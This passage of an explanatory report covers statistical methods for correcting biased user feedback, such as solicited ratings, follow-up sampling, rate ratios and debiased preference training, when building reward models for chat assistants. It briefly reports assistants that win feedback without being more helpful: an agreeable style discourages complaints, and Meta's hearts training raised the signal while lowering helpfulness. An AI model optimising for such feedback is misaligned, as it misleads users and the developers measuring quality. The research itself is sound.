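The other assistant, Qwen3-Instruct-4B, also scored highest with ImplicitRM on all three tests. These results show that differences between reward models carried over to the assistants' behaviour. But the paper gives no scores for the assistants before this training, so we can't tell how much any reward model improved them. The judge also counted every refusal as safe, and the team did not report whether the assistants remained helpful.

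This experiment simulated copying only for replies that graders considered relatively harmless, but real users may copy harmful ones. Someone who asks for malware is more likely to copy a reply that contains it than one that refuses, and a reward model trained on those copies would learn to score the malware higher than the refusal.

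## How should randomly solicited ratings be collected and used?

A company can avoid much of the guesswork in the previous sections by choosing some replies at random and asking the users who received them for a rating. If 1,000 users are asked and all answer, their average rating will usually be within 2.5 percentage points of the true average, whatever makes other users volunteer ratings or stay silent. Many people ignore the question, so the company also needs to follow up with some of them. These *solicited ratings* are usually too few to train a reward model on their own, but they can show how misleading the volunteered ratings are and help correct them.

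### Choosing whom to ask

After each reply, the product asks for a rating at random, say one time in a hundred. Whether it asks must not depend on how the conversation went. The log must record the probability of asking, whether the question appeared, and what the user did. If it records only the answers, an analyst can't tell a user who ignored the question from one who never saw it.

If the company asks 1,000 users in the running example and all of them answer, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.3 percentage points. The standard error is the same whether the log contains 100,000 replies or 10 million.

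The chance of asking for a rating can vary between conversations. A company might ask in 1% of English conversations and 10% of Icelandic ones, then give each English rating ten times the weight of an Icelandic one. This is inverse propensity weighting, but the company doesn't have to estimate the probabilities of asking because it set them.

The company also has to decide whether to sample sessions or users. Suppose half of users have nine sessions a week and like 90% of them, and the other half have one session a week and like it 50% of the time. A random sample of sessions would give 86% satisfaction, while asking a random sample of users about one session each would give 70%.

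Regular random samples can also show when quality falls, if they are large enough. In March 2026, Anthropic began investigating reports that its coding tool, Claude Code, had got worse, but at first struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. Several changes had each affected a different slice of traffic at a different time. Suppose such a change lowers satisfaction from 80% to 60% in a tenth of sessions, and so from 80% to 78% overall. Anthropic would need about 6,500 answers a week to have an 80% chance of detecting the overall drop from one week to the next. If it already suspected the right slice, the 100 or so answers from that slice in a weekly sample of 1,000 would probably be enough.

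### What companies do

Call services have long asked only some of their users for ratings. Skype for Business asked after 10% of calls by default, according to Microsoft's *Rate my Call in Skype for Business Server*. Administrators of Microsoft's call-centre software can choose any frequency from every call to one in a hundred, according to the company's *Rate call quality and provide feedback on improvements*.

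Microsoft Teams records enough for an administrator to work out what share of the people asked gave a rating. Microsoft (2025) announced that, from January 2026, its dashboard would show 5 for a thumbs up, 1 for a thumbs down, 0 if the user saw the survey but didn't submit it, and a null value if the survey never appeared. Since April 2026, a 0 can also mean that the user submitted the form without rating the call, according to Microsoft's *What is Call Quality Dashboard (CQD)?*. Some of these users may have ticked a specific problem, so an analyst who treats every 0 as a non-response could miss complaints.

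Claude Code users sometimes see the question "How is Claude doing this session?" A setting controls the probability that it appears in an eligible session, and Anthropic gives 0.05 as an example. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company records the rating or that the user pressed "Dismiss", but doesn't store the conversation with it. The user may then see a separate request to let Anthropic look at the transcript. The company says it cannot use the ratings, or transcripts shared this way, to train its models. Anthropic can therefore use the survey to measure satisfaction but not to train a reward model.

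Users can turn the survey off, which leaves them out of the results. The blog post *Disable "How is Claude doing this session" feedback prompts in Claude Code* explains how to do this and notes that the question sometimes appears "mid-flow". If dissatisfied users are more likely to turn the survey off, the results will overstate satisfaction.

Anthropic's *Create surveys for your organization* also describes a tool that business customers can use to survey their own staff. The survey appears at a natural break and never interrupts a running task. Each person sees a given survey once, and administrators can see how many people it reached and what share answered. But it goes to everyone in the chosen groups instead of a random sample, and the default questions are about how people use Claude, not whether a particular reply was good.

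The number of prompts needed depends mainly on the precision the company wants, so small products have to interrupt a larger share of their sessions. If 30% of people answer, getting 1,000 answers takes about 3,300 prompts. That is about one prompt per 300 sessions for a product with a million sessions, and one per three sessions for a product with 10,000.

### When people don't answer

Randomly selected users are a fair sample of all users, but those who answer may not be. If the company in the running example asks 2,000 users and dissatisfied ones are twice as likely to answer, the ratings will overrepresent dissatisfied users.

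| | Asked | Answered | Didn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 1,600 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Dissatisfied | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| All | 2,000 | 600 | 1,400 |

Only 67% of the answers are positive, although 80% of users are satisfied. This is still much closer than the 44% from volunteered ratings, because dissatisfied users are twice as likely as satisfied users to answer when asked, but five times as likely to volunteer a rating. Asking more people would not reduce the 13-point error. Without any assumption about the 1,400 people who were asked but didn't answer, the share of satisfied users could be anywhere from 20% to 90%.

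In 1946, the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed a remedy, now called *double sampling*, for nonresponse in surveys that begin with cheap postal questionnaires. Interviewers visit a random sample of the people who didn't reply, and their answers are used to represent that whole group.

Suppose the chat company picks 140 of its 1,400 silent users at random and manages to get an answer from all of them. On average, 120 are satisfied and 20 are not, or 86% satisfied. The estimate is

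0.3 × 66.7% + 0.7 × 85.7% = 80%,

where 0.3 and 0.7 are the shares of people who did and didn't answer the first time. The standard error is 2.2 points, although the company had to pursue only 140 people. The best share to follow up depends on the cost. If each follow-up becomes four times as expensive, the company should follow up half as many.

A second pop-up is unlikely to persuade everyone to answer, so a company might need to send personal emails, pay people or phone them. Suppose only some of the 140 answer, and dissatisfied users are again twice as likely to do so. Then 75% of the follow-up answers are positive, and the estimate is 72.5%. After a week, a user may have forgotten the reply or discovered that its advice was wrong, so the follow-up may measure something different from the first question.

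Paying everyone from the start would raise the answer rate but might attract a less representative group. In the Norwegian employment survey described earlier, people who joined for the chance of a prize moved the average further from the truth, while those who answered only after a late reminder moved it closer.

### Estimating the rate ratio

Solicited ratings can reveal how strongly satisfaction affects who volunteers. They estimate the true odds of satisfaction, so the earlier formula for κ becomes

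κ = odds among solicited ratings / odds among volunteered ratings.

If everyone who is asked responds, the solicited share in the running example is 80% (odds of 4). The volunteered share is 44% (odds of 0.8), so κ is 4/0.8 = 5. The company should take the volunteered ratings from replies where it didn't ask for one, because a user who has just answered a survey may see no reason to press thumbs up as well.

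With 1,000 solicited and 180 volunteered ratings, the standard error of log κ is

√(1/800 + 1/200 + 1/80 + 1/100) = 0.17,

where the four numbers are the counts of positive and negative ratings in each group. The 95% interval for κ is about 3.6 to 7.0. Most of the uncertainty comes from the volunteered ratings. Collecting 10,000 solicited ratings would narrow the interval only to 3.7–6.7, but waiting until the log holds 1,800 volunteered ratings would narrow it to 4.2–6.0.

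The estimate of κ is also biased if satisfaction affects who answers the survey. If dissatisfied users are twice as likely to answer when asked, the solicited share is 67% and the estimated κ is 2.5, half the true value.

### Making the two kinds of rating comparable

Calculating κ requires solicited and volunteered ratings to measure the same thing. Claude Code's survey asks about a whole session, while a thumbs button usually applies to one reply. Suppose 95% of replies are satisfactory, and a ten-reply session is satisfactory only if every reply is. If bad replies occur independently, 60% of sessions are satisfactory. If the true κ is 5, 79% of volunteered thumbs are up. A company that compared the 60% with the 79% would estimate κ at 0.4 and wrongly conclude that satisfied users rate more often.

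People may also answer differently because someone asked. Suppose a fifth of survey respondents press either button at random to dismiss the question. The solicited share then falls from 80% to 74%, and the estimated κ falls from 5 to 3.6.

The survey's design also affects the ratings. Teams previously used a two-page form with a five-star scale, and its new survey is a single page with thumbs and a list of problems. Microsoft warned administrators to expect more poor ratings and called the increase "a measurement effect, not a quality regression". It attributes the increase to dissatisfied users becoming more willing to report poor calls. But the scale also changed, so some callers who would have given a middling number of stars may now choose thumbs down. Microsoft advises administrators to wait until the rate of poor ratings settles before choosing a new alarm threshold.

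A company can check for such effects by asking some people to re-rate replies they have already rated, much as the Yahoo! study compared listeners' two ratings of the same song. Agreement between the two ratings would be reassuring, but it would provide little evidence about people who never volunteer a rating.

### When the rate ratio carries over

The survey measures average quality directly in the month when the company collects solicited ratings, so κ isn't needed for that. An estimate of κ is useful for months or topics that have volunteered ratings but few solicited ones. For example, if half of next month's volunteered ratings are positive, a κ of 5 implies that 83% of users are satisfied. The interval of 3.6–7.0 for κ gives a range of 78–87%, before allowing for sampling error in the new ratings.

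This is reasonable if the buttons, the users and the assistant stay much the same. A change in the assistant's style could make the correction inaccurate, although Morandi and Viswanathan expect rating habits to carry over even to other products with the same buttons. Suppose the company replaces its plain assistant with the agreeable one from earlier sections, which also satisfies 80% of users but has a κ of 1. Then 80% of volunteered ratings are positive, and applying the old κ of 5 gives an estimated quality of 95%.

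A small survey would reveal the mistake. If everyone asked responds, 200 answers give a standard error of 2.8 points, far less than the gap between 80% and 95%. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest comparing the corrected estimate with a small set of human-judged conversations. But if the judges are annotators, a gap could also mean that they and the users want different things.

Carrying κ from one topic to another is harder. Even if κ is 5 within every topic, it can be different for the whole product. Suppose half of the replies are about code and half are chat, and users are satisfied with 60% of the coding replies and 90% of the chat replies. Satisfied users rate 2% of coding replies and 0.2% of chat replies, and dissatisfied users rate five times as often in each topic. Most ratings then come from dissatisfied users rating coding replies, and κ for the whole product is 8.9. The company should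 therefore compare solicited and volunteered ratings within each topic.

Estimating κ separately for each topic takes far more data. If the 1,000 solicited and 180 volunteered ratings are spread evenly over 20 topics, the interval for κ in a typical topic is about 1.1 to 22. A hierarchical model can narrow this interval by assuming that topics resemble one another, but that assumption could hide a topic or style with an unusual κ.

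### Prediction-powered inference

A small random sample can also correct a large set of predictions. The company could have a language model judge every reply in the log, but the judge may be wrong about what users like. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced *prediction-powered inference* for this situation in 2023. For an average, the estimate is

average prediction over the whole log + average of (rating − prediction) over the solicited ratings.

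Suppose the judge approves 95% of the replies that satisfy users and 50% of those that don't. It approves 86% of the replies in the log. Of the 1,000 replies with solicited ratings, users rate 80% positively and the judge approves 86%, so the correction is −6 points and the estimate is 80%. The estimate would be right on average even if the judge were useless, because the random sample measures the judge's error.

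The judge's accuracy affects only the estimate's precision. A later version of the method, PPI++, multiplies the judge's predictions by a weight estimated from the data, so that a poor judge has less influence. The table assumes 1,000 solicited ratings, full cooperation and a very large log, and its last column uses the best weight.

| Satisfactory replies approved | Unsatisfactory replies approved | Standard error (points) | Standard error with the best weight |
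|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | No judge | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 80% | 80% | 1.79 | 1.26 |
| 95% | 50% | 1.17 | 1.08 |
| 95% | 10% | 0.77 | 0.72 |

With the most accurate judge, 1,000 answers are as informative as about 3,000 without a judge. The predictions from the judge in the second row are unrelated to whether a reply is good, so using them at full weight only adds noise.

The formula is the doubly robust estimator with a known, constant probability of asking. It failed in the running example because its correction came from volunteers, but it works here because the correction comes from a random sample. Even a reward model trained on volunteered ratings could supply the predictions. In the running example, that model predicts 44% for every reply, and the correction from the solicited ratings adds the missing 36 points. But the result would be no more precise than the survey alone, because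 a constant prediction doesn't distinguish between replies.

Selective answering still biases the estimate, though a good judge reduces the bias. If dissatisfied users are twice as likely to answer, the estimate is 67% from the answers alone, 73% with the judge in the third row, and 78% with the judge in the last row.

### Correcting an AI judge during training

The same idea can correct a training loss. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies it to assistants trained on pairs of replies, where a few pairs have reliable human labels and many have labels from an AI judge. AI judges may prefer replies that are longer, shown first, or similar to their own writing. Xia and colleagues note that simply mixing in some human labels does not generally correct these biases.

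Their first method, DB-DPO, modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an assistant on preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. The AI judge also labels the pairs that people have labeled, so developers can compute the loss on those pairs twice, once with each set of labels. The new loss is

loss on AI-labeled pairs − weighted average of (loss with AI label − loss with human label).

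For example, if the judge prefers the longer reply more often than people do, the second term offsets the extra push towards length. The human-labeled pairs need weights because they may come from a different source than the AI-labeled pairs. A pair gets more weight if the assistant that produced the AI-labeled pairs would have been more likely to write it. When these probabilities are unknown, developers can estimate the weights with a classifier that tells the two sources apart.

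Xia and colleagues prove a limit on how far the trained assistant can fall short of the best one available. One part of this limit depends on the rate at which the judge disagrees with people, divided by the number of human labels, so halving the disagreement has the same effect on that part as doubling the labels. Another part comes from errors in the weights and disappears if the weights are known.

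Their second method, DIPO, estimates how often people would prefer the assistant's replies to those of a reference model, then trains the assistant to raise that figure. Unlike DPO, it doesn't assume that a single score can capture a reply's appeal. Xia and colleagues prove that a version of its estimator is as precise as any can be when AI labels are plentiful, provided the AI judge's predictions approach human preferences as the data grow. If the judge stays biased, the correction can still remove the bias, but the estimator may not reach that precision.

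They tested both methods on positive film reviews, summaries and dialogue, with reliable labels for 20% of the data. They gave the judge a different bias in each task, towards the first option, longer text or its own style. The judge agreed with the reliable labels only 63–67% of the time. Both methods did better than training on the mixed labels and came close to training with reliable labels for all the data.

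The new, "reliable" labels in these tests came from models, however, not people. A sentiment model labelled the reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the data for the other two tasks. The results therefore show that the methods can recover one model's preferences when another model gives biased labels. With real users, the correction would move the assistant towards the preferences of those who answer, so any bias in who answers would carry over.

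### Combining random and volunteered ratings in recommender systems

*Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* tested similar combinations on real ratings from the Yahoo and Coat datasets. It used all the volunteered ratings and 5% of the random ones for training, which came to 311,704 volunteered and 2,700 random ratings for Yahoo, and 6,960 and 232 for Coat. It used another 5% of the random ratings to choose settings and the rest for testing.

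One method, AutoDebias, uses the random ratings to adjust its propensities and its predictions of missing ratings. It tries a training step on the volunteered ratings, checks how well the resulting model predicts the random ones, and adjusts its corrections to improve those predictions. According to the paper, this can fail if something unrecorded affects both who rates and what they think, because propensities based only on recorded facts will then be wrong.

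Its own method adds a further weight to each part of the loss. A second model learns these weights so that the weighted loss on the volunteered data matches the average loss on the random ratings. A penalty discourages extreme weights. Training alternates between updating the weights and the recommender. The table shows AUC for both datasets and, for Yahoo, nDCG@5, which measures the ranking of the top five songs.

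| Training | Yahoo AUC | Coat AUC | Yahoo nDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ratings only | under 0.60 | under 0.60 | under 0.60 |
| Volunteered ratings only | 0.727 | 0.747 | 0.550 |
| Both, pooled | 0.730 | 0.750 | 0.554 |
| AutoDebias | 0.741 | 0.766 | 0.645 |
| AutoDebias with the new weights | 0.749 | 0.772 | 0.670 |

The random ratings were too few to train a good model on their own. Pooling them with the volunteered ratings barely helped, unsurprisingly, since they made up less than 1% of the Yahoo total. They were much more useful for correcting the volunteered ratings. On Yahoo, this correction improved the top five songs far more than it improved AUC. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, weights based only on the number of stars left the ranking of songs unchanged.

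Matching the average loss does not guarantee the right weight for each rating, because it is a single condition on hundreds of thousands of weights and many sets of weights satisfy it. For example, weights that are too high for jazz and too low for rock could produce the same average. The learned weights improved results on the test ratings in these two datasets, but a company would need enough random ratings of both jazz and rock to check whether the corrected model was right about each.

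## Are these corrections feasible for conversational reward models?

With some solicited ratings, a company can realistically correct its estimates of an assistant's average quality, the difference between two versions, or the score for each broad topic. Nobody has yet shown that a correction makes a reward model score each reply correctly. Most of the methods come from settings such as film ratings and clinical trials, and several of their assumptions are harder to meet in chat.

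### One reader per reply

Thousands of people may see the same film in a catalogue, so a recommender system can estimate the film's feedback propensity by counting how many of them rated it. A chat reply usually has one reader, so the log shows only whether that person left feedback. Developers have to predict the reply's propensity from its text, by pooling it with similar replies.

The number of ratings limits how many kinds of reply can have their own estimated rating rate. Each estimate has a relative standard error of about one over the square root of the number of ratings, so reducing it to 10% takes 100 ratings. That requires about 17,000 replies of each kind at the 0.6% rate of Google's coding assistant, and about 100,000 at Meta AI's 0.1% rate for hearts. A log of 10 million replies could therefore support about 600 kinds of reply at the higher rate and 100 at the lower one.

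That is plenty for topics, but a reward model has to compare candidate replies to the same message, which may differ only in tone or in one wrong line of code. A neural network will still output a propensity for each reply, but at this level of detail the output depends heavily on which replies the network treats as similar.

### Replies that almost nobody rates

If users rate a kind of reply 0.05% of the time, each rating has a weight of 2,000. Suppose a log of a million replies contains 100,000 of this kind, and users rate 1% of the other 900,000. The log would hold about 50 ratings with a weight of 2,000 and 9,000 with a weight of 100. Suppose also that 80% of users are satisfied with each kind of reply and that ratings are missing at random within each kind.

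Average quality can still be estimated precisely, with an effective sample size of about 3,400 and a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. The score for the rarely rated kind has a standard error of 5.7 points. If a reward model also has to compare two styles within that kind, with 25 ratings each, the standard error of the difference is 11 points.

Recording more about each conversation can make overlap worse. Extra detail makes it more plausible that ratings are missing at random, but it can also split a group of replies with a moderate propensity into one with a higher propensity and one with a tiny propensity. For example, a topic with a 1% rating rate might be half practical questions, which users rate 1.95% of the time, and half personal worries, which they rate 0.05% of the time. Accounting for this split changes the weights from 100 for every rating to about 51 for practical questions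 and 2,000 for personal worries. Ignoring it avoids the extreme weight, but the analyst may then be wrong about who rates.

Some replies have no chance of being rated. When a program calls the assistant and processes the reply automatically, nobody sees a rating button, although the person running the program may be unhappy with the result.

### Unknown or extreme logging propensities

A company that wants to estimate how a different assistant would have performed also needs logging propensities, which it may not have stored. Recomputing them later requires the exact model, hidden instructions and sampling settings that produced each reply. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out that the system behind a preference dataset is not always known, and that several models may have written the replies.

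Even known propensities can be too extreme to use. If a model always writes its most likely reply, that reply has a propensity of 1 and every other reply has a propensity of 0, so the log contains no evidence about the alternatives. If the model samples its words at random, every reply has some chance of appearing, but the weights for long replies become extreme, as in the earlier 500-token example.

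### Rating habits that change

A film stays the same for years, but companies replace their models and redesign their buttons every few months, which can make old propensity weights wrong. Some of the resulting errors are easy to catch. In the earlier example, users rated 3% of replies on desktop and 1% on phones. If a redesign halves the phone rate and the company keeps the old weights, the estimated quality falls from the correct 80% to 77%. The company can easily detect this error because the weights for 10,000 replies now add up to only 7,500, and it can correct the error by fitting the propensity model to the new log.

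A change in κ, for example when a new model's agreeable manner discourages complaints, leaves no such trace. Training on a corrected reward can also change κ, because it moves the assistant towards replies that were rare when the company estimated the correction. The company would therefore need to measure κ again after each major release. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar similarly recommend targeted interventions in data collection, because observational data alone may not support the generalisations a reward model must make.

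### Early experiments with parsing and translation

Researchers tried to train language systems on logged feedback well before ChatGPT. They ran into two of these problems: logs without random variation and ratings that carried little information.

*Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback* (Lawrence and Riezler, 2018) studies a system that turns questions about a map, such as how many hotels there are in Paris, into database queries. Few people can write such a query or count the 951 hotels in the database, so the researchers turned each query into short statements, such as the name of the town, which users marked as right or wrong. Nine recruited users judged 995 queries, at an average of 16 seconds per query.

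The system always gave its most likely query, so every logging propensity was 1 and inverse propensity weighting was impossible. Lawrence and Riezler instead trained a new model to give high probability to well-rated queries in the log. This objective alone can overfit to the old system's choices, so they divided it by the new model's average probability for the logged queries, a form of self-normalisation. They updated this average only periodically because computing it over the whole log at every step would have been too slow.

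The gains from real feedback were small. The starting model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 57.5%. Training further on the 531 fully correct queries raised it to 57.8%. The best method, which also rewarded the correct parts of partly correct queries, raised it to 58.4%. With simulated feedback on 22,765 questions, the same method reached 64.4%, so the small size of the human log was probably a major limitation. The experiment did not test any correction for missing feedback, because the recruited users judged every valid query they saw.

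*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used ratings volunteered by eBay shoppers, who could give one to five stars to the Spanish translation of a product's title. Shoppers gave 148,000 ratings to 69,412 titles, and more than half of the titles had an average of five stars.

Three bilingual experts re-rated 1,000 of the translations. Their average ratings had essentially no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05), although the experts also agreed poorly with one another. Three other annotators, asked to accept or reject the shoppers' ratings, accepted 42%, mostly high ones. Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that some shoppers were rating the product, its photo or their purchase instead of the translation.

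The table shows how well a translation model did after different kinds of training. BLEU measures overlap with reference translations, and higher is better.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 28.4 |
| Stars as rewards | 28.2 |
| Randomised stars as rewards | 28.2 |
| Imitating all rated translations, ignoring stars | 34.5 |
| Imitating only five-star translations | 34.4 |
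| Imitating a random subset of the same size | 34.2 |

Real star ratings were no more useful than randomised ones. The large gains came from imitating the old system's translations, which taught the model how product titles look, regardless of how shoppers rated the translations. A version of doubly robust estimation, which used a second model to predict the ratings, left BLEU unchanged and did worse on another measure of translation errors.

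Clicks during searches were more informative. When a shopper searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the team rewarded the model for using the shopper's search words. For example, if the shopper searched for *candado* (padlock), the model would be rewarded for using that word instead of *cerradura*, another word for a lock. This raised the share of search words that appeared in the translations to 68%, from 63% for a model that only imitated the clicked titles. BLEU barely changed, at 34.5 compared with 34.4.

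No correction for which shoppers leave ratings could have made the star ratings useful. Weighting can make the raters resemble all shoppers, but it can't add information about the translation if the ratings contain none.

### Correcting noise and selection together

In *CausalRM* (March 2026), Wang, Pan and colleagues train reward models on feedback such as clicks, copies and upvotes. They argue that this feedback is sometimes wrong, and that users give it mostly on replies they feel strongly about. They try to correct for wrong feedback with a noise-aware loss, and for selective feedback by weighting each example according to the user's probability of giving feedback on that reply.

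Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, a later paper by several of the same researchers, show how a noise-aware loss can work. Let μ be the chance that a satisfied rater presses thumbs down, and ν the chance that a dissatisfied rater presses thumbs up. If ℓ₁ is the reward model's loss when the label is "good" and ℓ₀ its loss when the label is "bad", the corrected losses are

thumbs up: [(1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀] / (1 − μ − ν)

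thumbs down: [(1 − μ)ℓ₀ − νℓ₁] / (1 − μ − ν).

On average, these corrected losses equal the losses that honest ratings would have given, if μ and ν are right and add up to less than 1. Suppose μ is 10% and ν is 20% in the running example. The 80 satisfied and 100 dissatisfied raters then give 92 thumbs up and 88 thumbs down. The corrected loss counts each thumbs up as 1.14 good ratings and −0.14 bad ones, and each thumbs down as 1.29 bad ratings and −0.29 good ones. The totals are 80 good ratings and 100 bad ones, which match the numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied raters.

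This removes the noise but not the selection bias, since the positive share only returns to 44%. CausalRM's propensity weights would have to correct that bias. Its abstract defines the propensity as the probability that a given reply receives feedback. Such weights can't help here if they depend only on recorded facts such as the text.

Adding noise also makes identification harder, because it raises the number of unknowns from three to five while the log still provides only two numbers. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that noise rates for individual replies generally cannot be determined from noisy feedback alone.

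Wang and colleagues report that CausalRM improved assistants' results by 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two safety tests. The abstract doesn't specify the baseline or whether the feedback was real. They probably simulated the feedback, because they tested their reward models on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, none of which records users' clicks or copies. They also simulated feedback when they tested ImplicitRM on the same datasets.

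In the ImplicitRM tests, ordinary corrections did not reliably help. On two of the three datasets, a standard doubly robust method predicted the true labels less well than no correction. On PKU-SafeRLHF, for example, its R² was 0.50, compared with 0.55 without correction. The method treated silence as disapproval, which may explain the poor result.

### A few clean labels

CleanRM estimates the noise rates using a small set of trusted labels. One network predicts μ and ν for each reply, and the method uses these predictions to undo the noise. Training adjusts the network to bring the result as close as possible to the trusted labels on replies with similar text.

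Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the labels in each dataset clean and flipped some of the rest, at rates that varied from reply to reply. The table shows R² on clean test labels.

| Training | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| One noise rate for all replies | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Best competing method | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

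Estimating a separate noise rate for each reply worked much better than using a single rate, which is encouraging for estimating κ in a similar way, since it would also have to vary between replies. But the team's main comparison has no reward model trained on the clean 5% alone, so we can't tell how much the noisy labels added. Every training example also had a label, whereas more than 99% of the replies in a chat log might have none. The trusted labels for a chat log would have to come from users who answered a survey or from experts, who may not want the same things as users.

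### Doubly robust methods for a different problem

Xu and colleagues' method has a similar name to the estimators for missing ratings but solves another problem. Their data consist of pairs of replies, and a person has chosen the better reply in every pair. They want to know how often people would prefer a new assistant's replies to those of the system that produced the data. The estimate is

average predicted preference for the new assistant + weighted average of (actual choice − predicted choice).

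The weights depend on how much more likely the new assistant is than the old system to write each reply. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the right answer if either the preference predictions or the old system's probabilities are correct, so it still works if people's choices don't fit the standard assumption that each reply has a single underlying score. When the old system's probabilities are unknown, developers can estimate them by fine-tuning a model on its replies. The method also clips very large weights during training.

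None of this corrects for users who don't choose between the replies they are shown. Suppose a chat product shows a long reply and a short one, half of users prefer each, and those who prefer the short one are twice as likely to give an answer. Two-thirds of the answers then favour the short reply. The preference model learns this figure, and the correction doesn't change it because it uses the same answers. The method would estimate that the long reply wins 33% of the time instead of 50%, even with perfect knowledge of how the old system wrote its replies.

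Xu and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues' causal preference optimisation as an earlier use of doubly robust methods for language models. The method starts from texts that each have a numerical outcome, such as a reader's score, and is best suited to experiments that assign texts to readers at random. Random assignment ensures that different texts reach similar readers, but those readers may still not report what they think.

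### How much user feedback reveals

All these corrections assume that the feedback contains useful information about quality. Researchers disagree about how much it contains when users complain in their own words.

Liu, Zhang and Choi, who found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that praise is rare, considered user feedback a noisy training signal. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a large model rewrite replies with and without the user's feedback and compared the results using a reward model. The rewrites without feedback scored higher.

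Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison but also checked whether each revision fixed the original problem. They took 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had complained, and had a large and a small language model revise the replies with and without the feedback. The large model resolved 89% of the problems with the feedback and 70% without it, while the small model resolved 53% with it and 26% without. But when another language model compared the two revisions without being told about the complaint, it more often preferred the one written without feedback.

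Some of those preferences could be reasonable, since both revisions might have fixed the problem. So the team looked only at cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the problem and the one made without feedback did not. The judge chose the successful revision in 34% of these cases for the large model and 54% for the small one, with ties included in the remainder. In a related analysis, revisions made without feedback were more likely to change style than content.

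The evidence from real conversations is weaker than these figures suggest. A language model also decided whether each problem was resolved, and its agreement with a human annotator was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model judged whether each revision addressed the user's complaint, which favors the revision whose author had seen the complaint.

The team's second experiment avoids most of this uncertainty. They introduced errors into good replies to 500 difficult prompts, for example by reversing a condition in some code, so they knew what needed fixing. Agreement with the human annotator rose to 0.81. But the judge chose the only corrected revision in just 55% of cases for the large model, compared with 81% for the small one. The researchers found that a model tends to judge poorly on problems it can't fix without help.

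They also varied how much the feedback revealed. The table shows the share of introduced errors that each model fixed.

| Feedback | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 49% |
| The reply is wrong | 90% | 60% |
| What is wrong | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

The second row is the closest to a thumbs down. It helped, but much less than an explanation did. Every complaint in this experiment was justified, but real complaints are less uniform. A filter for feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question kept only 48% of the real examples. It would remove a complaint that a pasta recipe should have been vegan, for example, if the user hadn't mentioned this. Such a complaint is useful for serving that user but would be misleading training data for a reward model meant for everyone.

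These results suggest that written complaints contain information that a language model lacks. They don't show that complaints represent what silent users wanted, because every conversation in the natural sample contained a complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested revisions to individual replies rather than training, although they expect the results to carry over to training. Other researchers have begun training directly on user conversations, as in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* and Buening and colleagues' *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026). Meta AI's experiment with hearts showed that training can increase the feedback signal while making the assistant less helpful.

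### Testing a correction with a language-model judge

Developers often use a language model to judge whether a change to an assistant has improved it. The judge's blind spots matter especially when the change is meant to use information from users that the judge lacks.

Suppose a corrected reward model improves an assistant's replies to 600 messages and worsens its replies to another 400. If the judge recognises 34% of the improvements and 90% of the losses, it will prefer the new reply in 204 of the improved cases and the old reply in 360 of the worsened ones. Even if it wrongly prefers the new reply in the other 40 worsened cases, the new assistant wins only 244 of 1,000 comparisons, and the company would probably reject a correction that improved more replies than it worsened.

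Conversely, if an agreeable tone biases the judge as much as it biases users, the judge may wrongly approve a correction that rewards replies for discouraging complaints.

Tests on public datasets have a related limitation. A correction that does well on UltraFeedback, for example, has recovered GPT-4's opinions from simulated feedback. Replacing the judge with experts is also difficult. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found comparisons of long, technical replies prohibitively difficult for human annotators. The person who asked the question often knows best what they needed, so solicited ratings are the more direct test of user satisfaction.

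### Targets within reach

The table shows roughly how many solicited ratings a company needs for different purposes, assuming that everyone answers and overall satisfaction is about 80%.

| Purpose | Solicited ratings |
|---|---|
| Average quality, to within 2.5 points | 1,000 |
| Detecting a rise from 80% to 85% between versions | 900 per version |
| Quality of each of 20 topics, to within 5 points | 4,900 in total |
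| κ for one style in one topic, to within a factor of 1.5 | 240, plus 240 volunteered ratings |

The first three are feasible for a product with plenty of traffic. Nonresponse would still bias the results, but follow-ups can reduce the bias. Without solicited ratings, a company can compare two versions if it has good reason to think κ is the same for both. Its estimates of average quality and topic scores would depend on prior beliefs about rating habits, as in Morandi and Viswanathan's method.

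The last row shows why correcting a reward model is harder. Twenty topics with two styles each would require about 9,600 solicited ratings, which is manageable. A thousand combinations of topic and style would require 240,000, and even those categories would be too coarse to capture the differences between individual replies. Developers could train a network to predict κ from the text, much as CleanRM predicts noise rates, but no published test has shown that this works when real users leave no feedback.

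The largest companies might be able to avoid the correction. If a product sent 100 million replies a week and asked for a rating after 1% of them, and users answered 30% of those requests, it would collect 300,000 ratings a week. That could be enough to train a reward model directly on those ratings, if the company's privacy terms allowed it. The model would still learn only the preferences of the people who answer.

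A company that corrects its reward model could test the result with a fairly small survey. It would find replies that had the same score before the correction, then ask users to rate some that the correction had moved up and some that it had moved down. If 85% of users were satisfied with the replies moved up and 75% with those moved down, about 250 ratings from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The company would have to request ratings at random within each group and check that users were equally likely to respond in both.
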